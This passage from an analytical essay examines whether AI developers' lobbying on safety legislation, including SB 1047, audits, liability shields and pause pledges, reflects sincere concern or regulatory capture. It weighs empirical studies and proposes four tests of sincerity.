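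The complaint about open models is harder to answer, because a size exemption does not help a large company that releases weights, as Meta does. It would have to meet the same safety standard as a closed developer but could not correct a mistake afterwards, because a release is irreversible. That is a real disadvantage, but a rule that ignored this irreversibility would favour open developers instead.

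The companies' record also fits poorly with the narrow theory of capture. Google and Meta could have afforded to comply with SB 1047 more easily than almost anyone, but both opposed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, might also try to influence a central regulator. The broader theory of capture, in which companies seek weak rules, better explains the 2024 opposition.

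### Lawsuits, officials and what can pass

Townhall's strongest point is that audits are a fixed cost while liability grows with what a product does. If expected damages came to 1 per cent of revenue, a company with revenue of $600 million would expect to pay $6 million a year, and one with $30 billion would expect to pay $300 million. A large developer that wanted to save money would therefore offer to accept audits and resist new grounds for lawsuits. OpenAI's record fits this fairly well, since it endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois and backed a bill to shield developers from some liability.

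Anthropic's record does not, since it opposed that shield and its June framework said that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, but his November essay repeated the June position.

Fear of political misuse became more plausible in June 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models without a law written for the purpose. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. This fear gives a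 company a reason to want a precise law with court review, but little reason to oppose all laws, because officials had already acted without one. It also cannot explain positions that companies took in 2024.

A company may instead ask for little because it thinks little can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A company that wanted some rules soon could reasonably have backed the modest ones. But company opposition partly determines what can pass, so a developer that helped to defeat a strict bill cannot cite the defeat as proof that asking for little was realistic. If this explanation is right, a company should also ask for more when the politics change. Amodei did so after the November elections, although he had already called for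 slower development in September.

Disagreement inside a company is easiest to see at Google. DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, whereas Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. A company can benefit from such a split, because its scientists' warnings earn trust while its lobbyists resist particular bills. Outsiders can't rule out that the split is strategic unless they have evidence of a real dispute, such as the protest inside OpenAI over Brockman's donation.

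Sincere concern is the hardest explanation to rule out. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks commercial motives matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper open models that are only about four months behind theirs. Someone who believes careful companies must stay at the frontier can sincerely conclude that whatever helps their own company compete also helps safety.

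The same difficulty applies to the companies' voluntary pledges. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. A company might do this and ask for a law that binds everyone because it worried about reckless rivals, or because it wanted credit for caution without having to restrain itself.

### What the systematic studies found

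Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider) as a way companies influence policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy.

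The interviews recorded informed opinions and did not measure influence. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews took place before the main fights over state laws. One expert doubted that companies wanted regulatory barriers, arguing that they had not yet found a way to make money from AI, but that is no longer a good reason for doubt.

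There is more evidence from other industries. Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger classified American lobbying records from 1999 to 2020. According to *Companies don’t always oppose regulation*, a post on the finance blog klementoninvesting, businesses supported new regulation in about two-thirds of the records that showed a clear position. Larger companies and those with a bigger market share were more supportive. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, but large companies may also have more to lose from an accident or from conflicting rules. The results could also be different for the records that showed no clear position.

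In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They used an AI model to extract citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related federal consultations. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to them.

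Tran and colleagues found little support for the claim that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. But a citation count does not measure how much a comment reveals, and a comment containing a developer's unpublished test results might cite nothing. The business category also includes many companies that do not develop frontier models. Comments may also matter less than other channels. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

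Two comparisons look at the developers individually. In one, Pielemeier and colleagues compared the published positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on slowing development, on duties such as audits and disclosure, and on cooperation between governments. They found that Zuckerberg's essay does not mention external audits. They call their work an initial compilation, and the results depend on which documents they chose. For example, they judged Microsoft largely by its 2023 paper, and they left out OpenAI's June blueprint, so they missed OpenAI's answer on whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

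The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

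The overall grades are a weak measure of lobbying, because only one of the 37 indicators covers it. The evidence for that indicator is also uneven. It lists no public position for OpenAI on SB 53, although it quotes the company's letter asking California to accept other frameworks. For Google's and Meta's positions on Illinois's SB 315, it cites only the opposition of their trade association, CCIA. It omits xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law.

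The institute itself campaigns on AI risk, and one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how much any one reviewer affected the result.

### Four tests

The most useful test of a developer's sincerity is whether its position puts the company at a disadvantage to its rivals. If every developer must wait 60 days, a company that was two months ahead is still two months ahead. The American Conservative argues that a shared slowdown would save the leading companies money, since they could cut research spending without fear of being overtaken. Supporting such a rule is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than delaying alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model. Endorsing a rule that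 regulates another industry, as OpenAI did with gene synthesis, is even weaker evidence.

A company should also hold the same position in different places. In September 2026 OpenAI backed four safety bills in California, but The Next Web noted that the company had not commented on a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state. Silence can have many causes, so this is only a hint of inconsistency. Contradictory requests made in the same month are stronger evidence of self-interest than a change over two years, which might reflect new capabilities or a new political situation.

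Comparing what companies request in private and in public can help distinguish bargaining from capture. A company that is bargaining should be able to explain openly what it gave up and why, while a company seeking weak rules has a reason to praise strong rules in public and soften them in drafts. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, wrote that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Anthropic's October draft bill is a recent example of this difference, though the company later defended it openly. The comparison is possible only when private documents become public, and embarrassing documents are more likely to leak than routine ones.

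Anthropic's contribution of about $40 million to Public First is hard to reconcile with the idea that its support for regulation is only talk. But a company trying to exclude its rivals would also spend money this way, so the donation is evidence of sincere concern rather than regulatory capture only if the laws it helps to pass cost Anthropic more than they cost its competitors.
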